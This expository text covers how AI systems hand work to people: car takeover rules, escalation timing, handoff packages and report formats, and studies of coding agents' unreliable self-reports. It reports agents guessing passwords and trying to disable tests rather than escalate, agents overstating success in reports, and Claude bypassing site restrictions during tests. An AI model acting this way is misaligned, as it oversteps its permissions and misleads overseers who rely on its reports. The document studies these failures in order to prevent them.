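At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Under the regulation, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², so it needs at least another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds before starting a normal fallback stop, but the road may not stay clear for that long. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve itself.

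The car also has to check that the driver can take over. If in the last 30 seconds it has not detected at least two kinds of sign that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, it treats the driver as unavailable and warns them. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

### How well drivers take over

Drivers can respond quickly and still drive badly. *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck et al., 2013) reports that drivers in a simulator decided faster with five seconds' warning of an obstacle than with seven, but generally handled the situation worse. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson et al., 2014) reports that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. Drivers may therefore still be working out what is happening after they have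 taken the wheel.

Response times also vary widely between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers to take control when nothing urgent was happening, and they took about 2 to 26 seconds. Under the UN rules, the car could have stopped before the slowest drivers responded. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that people responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover before, and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet. An average response time is a poor basis for a deadline because about half of drivers may need longer.

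Continuously displaying the system's uncertainty seems to help drivers take over from an automated car. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, tested such a display with 59 drivers in simulated snow. Those who saw it took control faster when they needed to, despite spending more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which was appropriate in snow. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, found that a display combining a stylised heartbeat with a number led to safer takeovers, but increased drivers' workload and made it harder for them to do anything else.

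In these simulator studies, researchers controlled the hazards and could make sure the display changed before trouble started. A language model's uncertainty is often less informative, as the puzzle experiment showed. A supervisor watching 20 chats could also spend the whole shift looking at 20 changing numbers. For customer service, it may be better to show only the cases likely to need a person soon, so that the supervisor can read the history before the request arrives.

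### Handing over in time

An AI system can work out when to hand over by counting backwards from the deadline, as the UN rules require for a motorway exit:

latest handoff = deadline − (time to find someone + time to read + time to act)

If an overseer has ten cases waiting and spends two and a half minutes on each, the eleventh waits 25 minutes before anyone opens it. A case that must be resolved within 20 minutes has to go to another person or move ahead in the queue.

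Some agents hand over much later than they could. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on software repairs, some of which were blocked by faults that only outside help could fix, such as files the agent had no permission to change. On average, the agents had enough evidence of the problem after about 7.5 steps, then made 38.9 more tool calls. About a third (34.0%) continued to the 80-step limit. Some guessed passwords or tried to disable tests, and every unsafe request the researchers detected on these tasks came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

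Giving the agents a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share that reached the limit to 6.7%. It also led agents to escalate needlessly in ten runs, when a temporary fault would have cleared after two failed attempts.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) suggests escalating when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, such as 90% for a medical agent or 50% for one that summarises text. Under the earlier cost formula, a 90% threshold implies that a medical mistake is only nine times as bad as a needless handoff, which seems low. Any such threshold is useful only if the agent's estimate of its chances is well calibrated.

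### What a handoff package contains

Roitman proposes a minimum package with five parts:

- *Goal.* The original request, word for word.
- *Progress.* What the agent has done, what it tried without success, and how things stand now.
- *Reason for stopping.* Why the agent escalated, with the evidence.
- *Saved state.* Everything needed to resume the work without starting again.
- *Suggested next step.* The agent's best guess at what the person should do, clearly labelled as a suggestion.

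An agent's reason for stopping affects what the recipient should do. Roitman distinguishes between an agent that is stuck, one that is making progress but doubts an assumption, and one that lacks a necessary ability. A stuck agent may need a new approach, and a doubtful one needs somebody to check the assumption. An agent that lacks permission to issue a refund needs someone with that permission, since advice won't help.

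In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents explained what had gone wrong more reliably than they described their own work. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of their escalation tickets and judged that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act. Almost all the tickets fully described the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming work, but 35.7% described progress incompletely, and nearly all the tickets that fell short had this flaw. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the eight models tested and rated its own tickets highest, although it did not know which model had written each ticket. The study did not have engineers try to use the tickets.

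The form probably explains part of this pattern. It covered the obstacle, the evidence, recovery attempts, the help needed and when work could resume, but had no separate field for completed work or what the agent had checked. Agents seem to fill in the fields they are given, so a developer who wants a contingency plan should add a field for it.

Some of the handoff package should come directly from the system's records. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over from one another, gives an example in which one part lists the changed files and latest test result as the software recorded them. A separate part contains the previous agent's account, including its remaining uncertainty. The same separation can help a person, because a log entry showing that a payment failed is more reliable than a model's report that it went through.

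The recipient also needs to know what they may not do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) uses workplace tasks in which a source record lists who can resolve the problem, which actions remain forbidden and which fallback is acceptable. The agent that acts next sees only a handoff note, not the full policy. A human recipient could be in the same position if the note reads "approval may be needed" when the policy forbids proceeding without it.

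Roitman's list covers what has happened and what to do next, but not what to do if the next step fails or the situation changes. The textbook's own example comes closer to a contingency plan. In a fictional system that monitors blood glucose, a safety check with low confidence in a recommendation passes it on with the specific concern, the confidence score and a more cautious alternative. The alternative is useful, but the message doesn't include a sign that would show when to switch to it.

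There is little direct evidence that such packages help people. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, added a monitor that could hand a failing agent's task to a person, along with its history and an explanation. The success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, but only three of the 517 monitored runs led to a handoff, and only one of those succeeded, which accounts for about 0.2 of the 7.8-percentage-point gain. The average run took about a ten-thousandth of a second, far too little time for a language model to answer, so the test was presumably a simulation.

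### A worked example

Suppose a customer of an online pharmacy tells its AI assistant at 3 pm that her insulin has not arrived and that she has none left for her 10 pm dose. The assistant finds that the courier has lost the parcel. It can prepare a replacement order, but only a pharmacist can approve it. A pharmacy near her closes at 6 pm.

In this invented example, finding a representative may take 15 minutes, reading the case 5, getting approval 20 and travelling to the pharmacy 40. The latest safe time to hand over is therefore 4.40 pm, and the assistant hands over at 3.05 pm. A pharmacist would have to check the medical instructions.

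> **URGENT: customer needs insulin before 10 pm today**
>
> **Do now:** Ask the duty pharmacist to approve a replacement. The customer needs an answer by 5.15 pm to reach the local pharmacy before it closes at 6 pm.
>
> **Goal:** The customer wrote, "I need my insulin before my 10 o'clock dose tonight."
>
> **Progress:** The courier last scanned the parcel at 6.12 am and cannot find it. I have confirmed her address and prescription but have not checked whether the local pharmacy has her insulin.
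>
> **Why I stopped:** Only a pharmacist can approve replacement insulin.
>
> **Saved state:** The replacement order is ready but not sent. The original order is still open.
>
> **Suggested next step:** Ring the local pharmacy about stock while the pharmacist reviews the order.
>
> **If things change:**
> - If the duty pharmacist has not replied by 3.30 pm, ring the on-call pharmacist.
> - If the local pharmacy has no stock or the customer can't get there by 6 pm, ask the pharmacist to arrange an emergency supply elsewhere tonight.
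> - If the parcel turns up, ask the pharmacist whether the insulin is still safe to use.
> - If the customer is vomiting, confused or breathing fast, tell her to call 999 now.
>
> **Do not** advise her to skip or reduce a dose. Only a pharmacist or clinician can do that.
>
> **Promised to the customer:** Someone will call her by 3.30 pm.

The first two lines tell the representative how urgent the case is and what to do, which may be all they have time to read before ringing the pharmacist. They can read the rest while on hold. "I have not checked" may save the customer a wasted journey, because a confident summary could suggest that the local pharmacy has her insulin. The last line matters because the representative is now responsible for keeping the assistant's promise.

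The assistant can then ask, "What will you do if the duty pharmacist hasn't replied by 3.30?" This takes a few seconds and serves the same purpose as the synthesis in I-PASS. In the protocol by Shahid and colleagues, whoever takes over at the end of a shift has to accept the handoff before the software reassigns the tasks. Under the same rule, the pharmacy's assistant could keep answering the customer until a representative accepted the case, and alert a supervisor if nobody had accepted it by 3.15 pm. An automated car similarly keeps driving until the driver responds.

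A recipient with ten seconds can't read an explanation of the system's uncertainty and escalation conditions, so the system should give a single instruction and carry out a safe fallback if nobody acts. If no safe fallback exists, the system should not rely on a person who may need half a minute to understand the situation.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that triage emergency patients, screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only tracks parcels would probably not count. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

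- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

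These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

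Article 14 is much less specific about handoffs than the UN rules for cars. It sets no minimum warning time and does not specify what a handoff must contain or what should happen if nobody responds. A provider could supply a stop button and train people to use it, yet still send them a case with 20 seconds left. The requirement for *effective* oversight gives a regulator grounds to object, but it is not yet clear how strictly regulators will interpret it.

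### Who is responsible after a late handoff

Critics of human oversight argue that it can turn the person into a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for an automated system's failure when they had little control over it. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

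A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how difficult it can be to assign blame. One of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before hitting her, too late for anyone to respond. But the safety operator's job was to watch the road, and she had been looking at her phone. The investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash had she been paying attention. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

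The operator was at fault, but that does not excuse a system that warned her 0.2 seconds before the impact. It also does not excuse an employer that relied on one person to watch an automated car for hours, which people are known to do badly. Blaming only her would leave both problems in place for the next operator.

A fairer rule is to hold recipients responsible only for harm they had enough time, information and authority to prevent. Someone investigating a bad outcome could ask whether a competent person who received the same handoff at the same moment would probably have avoided the harm. If not, responsibility should rest mainly with those who designed, deployed or staffed the system.

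Some rules for cars already follow a similar principle. The United Nations regulation makes the automated system responsible for driving while it is active, including during a takeover request, and requires a recorder that can show how the driver and the system interacted. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, until the time allowed for taking over runs out.

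Making developers liable for late handoffs would give them a reason to hand over too early and too often, which would overload staff with cases the system could have handled. Developers might also write very long packages so that they can later point to a warning in the thirtieth line. Investigators should therefore check when the handoff arrived, how many other cases the recipient had, and where the warning appeared.

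In the pharmacy example, a representative who accepted the case at 3.10 pm and then forgot to ring the pharmacist would bear much of the responsibility. If the assistant had kept chasing the courier until 5.50 pm, the representative would have had ten minutes for an hour's work. The record should therefore include both when the assistant first identified the need for a pharmacist and when it asked for help.

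## Reporting unfinished or unverified work by AI agents

The pharmacy's assistant stopped while the case was still open and a representative was there to take it. A coding agent more often stops because it has concluded that the work is finished. The person who asked for the work may have been in a meeting the whole time and will come back to a report. That report needs much of the same information as a live transfer, but it also has to allow for the possibility that the agent is wrong and the work is unfinished.

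### Why the report is often all that people read

People can usually read the full record of an agent's commands, their output and its reasoning to find out exactly what it did, but few have the time. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the average record was 167,389 characters long, about 65 times the length of the agent's latest report.

Most stretches of unsupervised work are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of its turns, measured from when it started work to when it stopped, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. People are unlikely to watch the screen for that long in case something goes wrong.

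People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Newer users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments.

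### When Claude Code stops, and when people stop it

The table gives the most common reasons, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself classified.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
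| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the model may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong time. People most commonly interrupted to provide context or corrections, so they were often telling the agent something it had not asked about.

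### How developers oversee agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched an agent work. Most gave agents small tasks, which made watching seem unnecessary, so the interviews provide little evidence about longer jobs.

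Review afterwards was the form of oversight they discussed most, and they had found ways to shorten it:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". Another read and approved each line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts in review as necessary adaptations to the amount of code that agents produce. If so, agents should write reports for someone who will skim them and believe the test results.

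In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 developers experienced in using AI agents. Eleven preferred an agent to consult them at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. A milestone report can help with both problems because it arrives while the work is small enough to follow.

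Writing down a developer's preferences may not be enough. Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code written rules for an imaginary cautious developer and set it two small tasks. Another model judged that 4 of the 11 changes needed the developer's approval, and Claude Code asked about 2 of them. The researchers' own agent, which learns from past approvals and refusals, asked about all 4, as well as 2 other changes. When the imaginary developer was permissive and wanted no questions, the researchers' agent still asked 4. The test was tiny and used simulated people, but it suggests that developers will first learn of some decisions they wanted to make when they read the final report.

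### What the reports leave out

Xu and colleagues measured how much of an agent's work a reader could reconstruct from its reports. Each agent investigated a known fault in an open-source program, repaired it, ran tests and reported the result, then assessed the remaining risk. After each of these four stages, a language model extracted facts from the full record, such as a failed command or a decision, and wrote a question and a correct answer for each. A second run of the model then tried to answer the questions from only some of the material, and a judge gave each answer full, half or no credit.

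The earlier figure of 52.0% was for a reader who had every report the agent had written, and a reader who had only the latest report did much worse.

| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| A structured summary alone | 3,015 | 45.2% |
| All the agent's reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal window | 25,477 | 73.6% |
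| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between readers of the reports and readers of the full record remained after successful repairs. At the final stage of the 30 tasks that hidden tests confirmed as fixed, the two groups scored 57.1% and 91.9% respectively, even though the agents had just been asked about remaining risks.

General facts about the code and the work made up 42.8% of the missing information, failures 16.6%, progress 15.9%, the computing environment 8.2% and risks 5.0%. A run contains fewer risks than facts, so the low figure for risks does not mean that agents reported them well. Information about failures was the most likely to be lost. An automatic classifier judged that the reports had not conveyed 89.4% of the missing information about them.

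In one case, an agent tried to compare its repair with the original code, but its command removed the repair from the files and then crashed before any test ran. The agent restored its work from a temporary backup, ran the comparison successfully and reported only the final result. Nothing was lost, but a supervisor might want to know that the agent had briefly undone its own work and needed the backup to recover it.

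Two people examined 195 of the gaps. One attributed 55.4% of the missing information to facts that the reports mentioned too vaguely to use, and the other attributed 59.2%. For example, one agent reported testing with a fake version of a database program but didn't say that it had written two test scripts or what each one did. Scores did not improve when Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a fact to a report. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by 18.9 percentage points, although the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence.

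The study had no human readers, which limits what it can show about supervision. A person might infer things that a model misses, or overlook things that it finds. Many of the questions also concern details a supervisor may never need, such as the names of those scripts. The researchers tried to allow for this by having two models pick the questions that mattered for supervision. On the questions both models chose, readers of the reports still scored 55.3%, compared with 91.4% for readers of the full record. Nobody has checked whether supervisors would choose the same questions.

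### What the reports get wrong

Yang and colleagues, who described the database repair that left the tables missing, studied *unfaithful* claims, meaning claims that the agent's own records contradict or do not support. They started with 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting in real conversations between developers and coding agents. They kept a claim only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem. That left 395 claims, and the records were good enough to classify 339 of them. Some claims fit more than one category.

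| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", although the agent had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 items on a to-do list that contained 10 |
| Faulty explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component blamed for silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

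Agents that overstated their success had usually done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests before it sent the change to the wrong place, so someone who took passing tests as proof would have accepted the report.

In 110 of the claims, part of the job was missing. One agent updated a form and reported that all the changes were in place, but it had not changed the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries. In 71, the work failed under a condition that the agent had promised to cover. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For example, after a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a stand-in for the real program, the agent assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

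These cases include only problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so they cannot show how common such claims are. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and 100 of those contained two or more. Some of the claims were harmless, such as a wrong count. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may be different for company software.

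Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. An unchallenged claim could do more harm because the next person or agent may build on it, much as in confidence laundering.

### How well software can catch false claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work before it. It looks for the patterns the researchers had found. They compared it with the same model given the same material and a simple question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports. The published percentages imply these counts:

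| | Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | False alarms, out of 1,872 sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| The simple question | 289 | 78 |

FaithDetector is accurate enough to be useful. A reviewer who checked only the claims it flagged would check 463 instead of 2,356, and about nine in ten of those would have a real problem. But the reviewer would never see the 63 problematic claims it missed. In one false alarm, an agent said an installation command had created a file. The command normally does, and the researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed it.

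The result may somewhat overstate how well the detector works. The same team found the patterns, labelled the claims and built the detector, so all three may share the team's blind spots. The comparison also left out claims that the records could not settle, which are the ones a reviewer would most need help with.

### Stopping instead of working around an obstacle

Sometimes an agent can only report accurately that it could not finish. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude had submitted real forms and bypassed site restrictions, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), and the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that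 Claude had also exploited basic software flaws to run commands. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than earlier incidents. Its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), found that in most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A workaround is easy to miss in a report because the task appears to have succeeded. For example, someone who asked for public records receives them, and nothing in the file shows that the agent bypassed a limit to get them.

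Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and Microsoft has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence on whether models would follow it.

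The rule has the right priority, but an agent has to be able to tell a restriction from a fault. If a download times out, the agent can reasonably try again or use an official copy elsewhere. If a page requires a login the agent doesn't have, somebody has decided who may enter. The agent should ask whether a person put the obstacle there on purpose, and if it can't tell, it should assume that someone did. This will cause some needless stops, as happened when Chen and colleagues gave agents a way to escalate. Those stops delay the work, but bypassing a restriction may harm someone who never agreed to the task.

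Stopping also has to leave the person with something they can use:

> I have collected 340 of the 500 records. The other 160 are behind a login, and I don't have an account. I haven't tried another way in. Someone with an account can download them, or I can finish the analysis with 340 and label it incomplete.

Developers who want such reports have to reward them. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the task and the report separately, because an agent can accurately describe a job it didn't finish. If only finished tasks earn credit, an agent has a reason to work around the login and leave the workaround out of its report.

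### A format for the report

Six headings cover the gaps and errors that the two studies found:

- *Done and checked.* Each result, with the check that supports it and the conditions the check covered.
- *Done but unchecked.* Work that exists but that nobody has tried in real use.
- *Not done.* Anything the person asked for that is missing, and what prevented it.
- *Assumptions made.* Guesses the agent relied on, and any workaround it used.
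- *Signs of a fault.* Escalation conditions, including checks to run for faults that nobody would otherwise notice.
- *How to undo the work.* The steps, how long they take, what they would lose, and when they will stop being possible.

The present action still comes first, above all six. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its orders from an old database to a new one. In this invented example, the agent switches the shop over at 14:05 on Tuesday and reports at 14:20:

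> **Orders moved to the new database. Refunds still need a real test.**
>
> **Do now**
> - Buy something cheap and refund it before 16:00, when staff start today's refunds. If the refund fails, ask them to wait and send me the error.
>
> **Done and checked**
> - I copied 1,284,298 of 1,284,310 orders. Apart from the 12 listed below, the number of orders and their total value match in both databases. *(Comparison log, 14:11)*
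> - I placed 20 test orders in the live shop after the switch. All 20 appeared in the new database, and I then deleted them. *(Test log, 14:16)*
>
> **Done but unchecked**
> - Refunds now use the new database. I tested them only with a stand-in for the payment company.
>
> **Not done**
> - The new database rejected 12 orders that have no customer number. I saved them in a separate file.
> - The nightly sales report still reads the old database, so tonight's will leave out orders placed after 14:05.
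>
> **Assumptions made**
> - 8,412 old orders have no time zone. I treated them as UK time.
>
> **Signs of a fault**
> - If a customer sees someone else's order, take the order page offline at once and ring Priya, the engineer on call.
> - If more than 5 checkouts fail in a ten-minute period (the average is 1), undo the switch at once.
> - At 09:00 tomorrow, an automatic check will compare new orders with payments. If it finds a missing order, or you have no result by 09:15, ring Priya.
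>
> **How to undo the work**
> - Run the "undo switch" script, which first copies orders placed since 14:05 back to the old database. It took 4 minutes when I tried it on a copy.
> - This works until 18:00 on Friday, when the hosting company deletes the old database.

The owner can skim this and still learn that refunds need a test before 16:00. Someone investigating odd dates next year can find the time zone assumption. "Refunds now use the new database" would have been true by itself, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that refunds worked.

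The trigger of more than 5 failed checkouts in ten minutes balances false alarms against delay. If failures average one per ten-minute period and occur independently, more than 5 will happen in a period by chance about once every 12 days. A trigger of more than 2 would go off by chance about 12 times a day, and the owner would soon ignore it. Real failures often come in clusters, so the agent should set the number from the shop's history if it can.

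The heading "Done and checked" works only if the agent lists what the person asked for and checks each part. Yang and colleagues describe another database migration, in which an agent had to add the same indexes, which speed up searches, to newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But when a table already had a certain kind of key, the program stopped before adding the indexes. The missing case would have been easier to see if the agent's report had listed each kind of table and the conditions tested.

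### What evidence to attach

A claim under "Done and checked" needs enough evidence for a reader to see what the check established. Four things matter most:

1. *The complete result.* One agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that said it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. That line can appear even when the checker has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.
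2. *What the agent checked.* The evidence should identify the exact version and place, because the healthy server in the "deployed and healthy" case was still running the old code.
3. *When it ran.* A test from before the last change does not cover that change.
4. *What it left out.* If the agent used a stand-in for the payment company, the line about refunds has to mention it.

The software that runs the agent should attach the logs, so the agent cannot retype or trim them. For a risky change, the reader should also be able to rerun the check.

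### Length and false neatness

The migration report is nearly 300 words long, which is too much for reporting a corrected spelling mistake. Two lines might be enough for a small edit: "Corrected the spelling on the contact page. I haven't checked the mobile version." The extra length is probably worthwhile for a large job. If a long report takes a minute to read and a false claim takes 12.7 minutes to sort out, long reports save as much time as they take if they prevent one false claim in every 12 or 13 reports. This is a rough guide, because the 12.7 minutes measure the agent's activity, not the user's time.

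Reports can improve without getting much longer. When Xu and colleagues gave a model the full record and had it rewrite reports at about the same length, scores rose by about 8 percentage points. Their structured summary scored nearly twice as high as the latest report and was only slightly longer, although it also covered earlier stages of the work.

The more serious risk is that a wrong claim looks more trustworthy under the heading "Done and checked" than in a loose paragraph, and a reader may take the heading as a reason not to check it. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, where people searched the web less when they saw a percentage beside each step of the AI's reasoning.

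Software can enforce part of the format by moving any item without an attached log to "Done but unchecked" and running a detector before the person sees the report. Neither step would reliably catch a real log attached to the wrong claim, so the reader should open the evidence for any claim they are about to rely on. The shop's owner, for example, should at least look at the comparison log before the hosting company deletes the old database on Friday.

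An agent could also avoid false claims by listing everything as unchecked, but the owner would then have to repeat work the agent had already done. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving evaluators an overstated report, an accurate one and an over-cautious one about the same work. A good scoring system should give all three the same credit for the task and rank the accurate report highest.

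## Measuring whether the handoff worked

The shop's owner could receive an accurate report about the new database and still forget to test a refund before 16:00. Scoring only the report would miss this mistake. Most tests of medical AI have the same gap, since they evaluate the AI's answer but not what people do with it.

### The chain of outcomes

A handoff prevents harm only if several things go right in turn. The table shows them for the man with the stomach ache, assuming he has appendicitis.

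| Link | What has to happen | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | It names the signs that should send him to hospital | Clinicians review it |
| It is conveyed | He supplies the facts the assistant needs, and its reply contains the right advice | Compare the conversation with the full case |
| He understands it | He knows that either sign is enough | Ask what he would do in a particular situation |
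| He remembers it | At 11 pm he recalls the signs or finds the message | Ask again later, or watch him look for it |
| He acts in time | He goes to hospital that night | Record when he seeks help |
| He avoids harm | Surgeons remove the appendix before it bursts | Find out what happened to him |

If each of the six links holds 90% of the time when the previous one has held, the chain holds 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Making one link perfect raises that to only 59%. If people act in time in only half of cases, no improvement elsewhere can lift the total above 50%. The calculation covers only what the handoff contributes, since some people will get help anyway, such as a man in agony who goes to hospital whether or not he remembers the advice.

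Success at one step of a handoff is often weak evidence of success at the next. Within days, many patients in Delft forgot part of what they had learned through teach-back. In Ethiopia, almost none of the families in the conditional group whose children were still ill on day 8 had gone back.

User satisfaction is an especially poor substitute for measuring the later links. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) studied 180 people making everyday decisions with an AI assistant that did or did not ask clarifying questions. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, but they also spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke an explicit requirement. They accepted such errors more often when a question had covered that part of the decision. An assistant still has to ask about symptoms before it can advise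 on them, but higher satisfaction afterwards is not evidence that users are safer.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the early links with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined being in one or two of ten medical situations, such as being a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

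The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models, and later had a language model play the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
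| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People given a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

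The figures for actions matter more to a handoff than the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5%, because someone can go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. Models tested alone chose the wrong action in over 40% of cases, so the advice needed to improve as well as the way it reached people. Perfect communication would have raised people's scores by perhaps 12 or 13 percentage points, and for Llama 3 the gap between the model and its users was not statistically significant.

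### Where the information was lost

Information was lost both from people to the models and from the models to people. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations when people described the cases themselves, compared with 94.9% when the models had the full text. People then listed a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their answers, so at least half of the conversations with a correct suggestion did not lead to a correct answer.

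Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out necessary information, and in 9 of those they never mentioned further symptoms. Doctors usually get such details by asking. Hua and colleagues cite a classic study of 80 new outpatients. The referral letter and the patient's history led doctors to the final diagnosis in 66 of those cases.

The models' suggestions were also hard to use. Their replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident". A reply that gives the most likely explanation and one thing to do now would leave people with fewer suggestions to choose from, although the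 trial did not test this.

Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two people sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A developer who tested only one phrasing could have recorded either a success or a dangerous failure.

### Why simulated patients did not predict it

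Recruiting people is slow, so developers often test an assistant by having another language model play the user. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were misleading about which cases were difficult. Each scenario ran ten times with each model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did, while real people's choices varied much more. Simulated patients' scores for naming conditions had no relationship to real people's scores.

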